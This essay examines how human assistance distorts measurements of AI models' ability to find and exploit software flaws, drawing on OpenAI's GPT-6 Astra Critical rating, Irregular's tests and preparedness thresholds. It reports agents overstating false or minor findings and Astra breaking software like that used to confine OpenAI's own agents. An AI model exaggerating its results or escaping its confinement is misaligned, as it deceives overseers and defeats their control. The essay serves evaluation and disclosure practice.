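The same model, which succeeds 30% of the time on its own, adds twice as many percentage points to the novice's success rate as to the expert's. The expert still succeeds far more often, at 80%. A government worried about how many people could become attackers would care most about the novice's gain, while the owner of a well-defended target might worry more about the expert's success rate.

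Whether the expert or the novice gains more from the model depends on the measure. The model lowers the expert's failure rate from 40% to 20% and the novice's from 95% to 55%. The novice's drop is larger in percentage points (40 against 20), but the expert's is larger as a proportion (50% against 42%). A report that gives uplift without the underlying rates can therefore mislead.

Some of each gain could come from the model succeeding by itself. If the novice and the model tried every task separately, and their successes were independent, at least one of them would succeed on 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 33.5% of tasks. That accounts for 28.5 of the novice's 40 points and leaves 11.5 from working together. The same calculation for the expert gives 72%, which accounts for 12 of the expert's 20 points. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone, so the successes would overlap more than this calculation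 assumes, and working together would explain more of the gain.

The autonomous rate is also a rough minimum for what a novice can do, since anyone who can start the agent and recognise a working exploit could let it run and succeed about 30% of the time. Cheng and colleagues predict, from tests without human helpers, that exploit development will require much less expertise as models like Claude Mythos Preview become widely available. That inference is reasonable for novices but weaker for experts, who in this example already do twice as well as the model.

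### Overstating autonomy and understating risk

Help that a tester doesn't report makes a model look more autonomous than it is. In the invented example, presenting the expert's 80% as the model's own result would overstate its autonomous rate by 50 percentage points. Readers can also miss help that is reported. Pedhapati disclosed his 20 hours of guidance in the Chrome case, but anyone who read only his title would think Claude had done the work alone.

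Testing the model without help can cause the opposite error. A company that measures the model's 30% and treats it as the most a user could achieve would underestimate what an expert could achieve with the model by the same 50 points.

In a case from Irregular and the security company Wiz, a single message telling an agent to search more widely might have been enough for it to succeed. They asked the agent to find out how an attacker had got into a customer's server, and gave it three directories that an earlier scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, trying sophisticated attacks on those directories, but didn't find the way in. A human investigator then ran a much larger scan and found it in about five minutes. It was a management page with a default password.

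The comparison slightly favours the human investigator, who started after watching the agent fail. Irregular also suspects that the three directories narrowed the agent's search. If so, information the testers meant as help made the agent perform worse.

### Help outside the conversation

Much of what people contribute does not appear in a log of messages, and some of it happens before the run. An experienced penetration tester solved all ten of Irregular's web challenges before the models tried them, so the agents were never given a target that couldn't be exploited, an assurance attackers don't have.

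A person also helps by choosing the target. Irregular's agents cost 2 to 2.5 times as much per success when they had to search a whole domain as when they were given one site at a time, and they no longer solved all nine challenges they could solve individually. A person who picks the right site therefore cuts the model's cost per success by at least half, even without knowing how to attack the site.

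Restarting an unreliable agent when it fails can make it dependable. On three challenges, the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, and Irregular counted these challenges as solved because four or five runs would probably be enough. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 83% at a 30% success rate and 99% at a 60% rate. Counting this way is fair if failures carry no penalty, but someone has to restart the runs or write a program that does.

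Selecting the best run can reverse a comparison. With three independent runs, the hypothetical model's chance of at least one success would rise from 30% to 66%, well above the novice's 45% from one assisted attempt. A tester who compared 66% with 45% could conclude that the novice made the model worse, when the difference came from the extra attempts.

A person may also have to identify which run worked. In Irregular's challenges, a secret text made this automatic. Without such a clear sign, its agents reported more false findings and exaggerated minor ones, so a person would have had to sort through the results. A person who rejects a false success also tells the agent that it has more to do, which it might never have discovered by itself.

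Published scores differ widely in how many attempts the model gets and how much help it receives. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Some of the scores count a single attempt, while others take the best of eight, twelve or sixteen. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench without a description of the flaw, whereas CyberGym supplies one. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI used the better of the results with and without nudges.

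The index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Help matters less for ranking models if they all get the same help on a given benchmark, but it can still make a score a poor guide to the chance that a model will succeed alone.

### What OpenAI's thresholds measure

A safety framework is a document that sets out what an AI company will do when a model becomes dangerously capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them even during development.

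To reach High, a model must remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. To reach Critical, it must either develop zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

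OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, divides cyber risk into three tiers. The table orders these tiers and the two levels by how much they depend on the model acting alone. It also includes a threshold for biological and chemical weapons for contrast.

| Threshold | What the model does | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
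| Tier 1 | Gives help equal to public resources, or material technical help with known methods | Assistance |
| Tier 2 | Gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks, for example through automation | Uplift, with automation as possible evidence |
| High | Removes bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example through automation | Mainly autonomous action |
| Tier 3 and Critical | Develops zero-day exploits without human intervention, or attacks from a broad goal alone | Autonomous action |
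| High, biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 | Uplift |

The biological threshold specifies which people and tools to compare against, so a tester knows what the control group should be. None of the cyber thresholds does this. Tier 2 mentions uplift to small organisations but doesn't define what they could do without the model, and a company could decide whether a model meets the threshold from automated tests alone.

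The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that High requires "automating", although models might greatly increase what people can do before they automate anything. The invented model, which fails 70% of the time alone but makes novices nine times as successful, is an example. The definition of High could still cover such a model, because it introduces automation with the word "including". In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI also described High as covering models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions.

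The objection is stronger against Critical. Suppose a model could build exploits for almost any system but always needed an expert to correct one step. Attackers with such an expert could do enormous damage, yet the model would not meet the condition about human intervention. It would presumably still count as High and need safeguards before release, but OpenAI would not have to apply the stricter ones during development.

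The wording also leaves "human intervention" undefined. It allows tools, because the first condition refers to a "tool-augmented" model, but it doesn't specify whether a restart or a person's check of the result counts as intervention. OpenAI could clarify this in its rewrite of the framework, which it announced in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

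### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That phrase is looser than the threshold's own wording, because a model could satisfy the phrase even if a person guided some of the steps.

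Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's perfect ExploitBench score counts the best of five attempts at each bug. OpenAI suspects that Astra's knowledge of old flaws inflated the score. Mythos Preview had built an unusually reliable exploit for one of the bugs, CVE-2023-6702. Astra, given the same bug, failed to exploit it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to achieve arbitrary code execution (ACE). ExploitGym's rules would have rejected Astra's exploit.

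OpenAI therefore assembled a private set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE) much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In another internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses to confine its own agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws used in that test were zero-days, and the models had the source code.

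The most relevant evidence came from tests on real products, in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and let it search for zero-days in hardened software, including a browser and an operating-system kernel. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not share knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of the research during the run.

Astra started with plenty of help: the source code, compiled copies of the software, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. An attacker could assemble much the same setup for open-source software, but attacking a product whose source code is secret would be harder than this test.

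Astra built a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the released version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. That request was only operational guidance, but it took expertise to notice that defences were missing. Astra had also effectively practised on an easier version of the target. It might have succeeded within 41 hours if it had started with the official release, but the test can't show whether it would have.

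In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours. The September announcement describes an exploit that combined several flaws, while the system card describes one that used a single flaw. Combining flaws is usually harder, but either exploit would be a serious result for a model that received no expert advice.

These are strong results for two products, but the threshold requires *many* hardened systems. OpenAI does not report how many products it tried, how many runs failed or what the work cost. Astra's success on two of two targets would be much stronger evidence than success on two of twenty.

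Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included a zero-day that let it run code on a widely used database server. Astra also exploited the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but with the browser's content sandbox switched off. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

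The two sets of results may be compatible. Irregular, the outside group whose tests of Astra's cyber capabilities appear in the system card, used environments without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra the web and dozens of sub-agents. The two groups may also have tested different products and meant different things by "hardened". Still, Irregular did not reproduce the finding that matters most for the threshold.

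On this evidence, Astra can develop exploits for unknown flaws in at least some well-protected software without expert direction. The claim that it can do so in "many" such systems relies more on OpenAI's judgement. The company had some reason not to exaggerate, since the rating had drawbacks, including delays to parts of Astra's development. A precautionary rating is also easier to defend than a late one, because OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

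The published account of a later model is even less clear about human help. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers "used" GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and that it "helped" develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Either verb could describe anything from a researcher only starting the model to one working with it for weeks. The numbers are impressive for a person working with a model, but without knowing what the researchers did, they are weak evidence of what GPT-6 Cyber can do alone.

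### Testing without help or with the best help available

A good reason to report the unaided model's results first is that they are easier to compare. Two companies can run the same automated test with the same harness, but they can't hire the same expert. Testers can also repeat an unaided run easily, so they can measure how often the model fails.

Autonomy also affects how many exploits can be produced. Suppose an expert working with a model succeeds in 80% of attempts but spends 20 hours on each. In a 40-hour week, the expert could make two attempts and produce 1.6 exploits on average. A model working alone with a 30% success rate and a budget for 100 attempts on different flaws would produce 30 on average. The model would produce many more exploits despite its lower success rate because a person's time wouldn't limit the number of attempts.

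One objection to using unaided performance as the baseline is that "unaided" covers too many different setups to be neutral. GPT-5.5 did far better in Codex with automatic nudges than without them, so its unaided score depends heavily on whether those nudges count as aid. Testers also choose the model's tools, time limit and information, and an attacker may choose better ones.

Those who prefer to test with the strongest realistic help argue that a skilled attacker has no reason to leave a stuck model without help. OpenAI notes that in most vulnerability research with agents, a person directs the agent, points it at familiar code and stops it from pursuing dead ends. Irregular concluded from its tests of 2025 models that human direction combined with AI execution worked best. A test without human help may therefore miss the most dangerous way to use the model.

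A result achieved with an expert's help is hard to interpret. The expert might have succeeded without the model, so the test needs a control group of experts working without it, and such experts are scarce and expensive. Testing with the strongest help also doesn't represent most attackers, who couldn't recruit someone that skilled.

How much weight to give the aided and unaided results depends on the danger a company is trying to prevent. In its September announcement, OpenAI says that people could misuse models like Astra, or that the models could take harmful actions nobody authorised. Nobody is helping the model in the second case, so the unaided result matters there. Safeguards against misuse should reflect what skilled people can achieve with the model, so a low unaided score is poor reassurance. A company facing both dangers needs both tests. It makes sense to publish the unaided result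 first, because readers need it to tell what the helper added.

### What testers should disclose

The table lists what readers need in order to separate the model's work from other people's, and what OpenAI published about Astra's browser test.

| Item | What to publish | Astra's browser test |
|---|---|---|
| Information given | Any description, patch, source code, crashing input or hint | Source code, compiled copies, tools and web access |
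| Messages sent | Everything a person or harness sent during the run, and when | An opening goal and a request to adapt the exploit, but no full log |
| Human hours and expertise | Who prepared, watched and checked the run, and for how long | OpenAI's own experts, with no hours given |
| Attempts | Every run and target, including failures and abandoned runs | One success, with no total |
| Budget | Money, tokens, running time and number of agents | 29 hours plus 12, with up to 64 sub-agents, but no cost |
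| Verification | Who or what confirmed the result, and what the model learned from the check | Experts, who found that the first copy lacked some defences |

Estimates of what an exploit costs often neglect human hours, which makes exploits look cheaper than they are. Irregular reports the *cost per success* for its web challenges, which is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. At $2 a run and a 30% success rate, each success costs $6.67 on average. Irregular uses this measure for attackers who can try many targets and retry without consequences, and acknowledges that it excludes the cost of building the agent, fitting it to a target and paying anyone who works with it.

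Those costs can be far larger than the model's. If someone earning $60 an hour spent ten minutes checking each of those runs, the cost per run would rise from $2 to $12, and the cost per success from $6.67 to $40. (The wage and the ten minutes are invented.) Building the agent would add more, though an attacker who reused it on thousands of targets would add little to the cost of each. Checking would still cost about the same for each run unless a program could do it.

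OpenAI had good reason not to name the products that Astra broke into, since users might not yet have installed the fixes. That reason doesn't apply to the number of failed runs, the hours its experts spent or the number of messages they sent, because none of these would help an attacker find the flaws.
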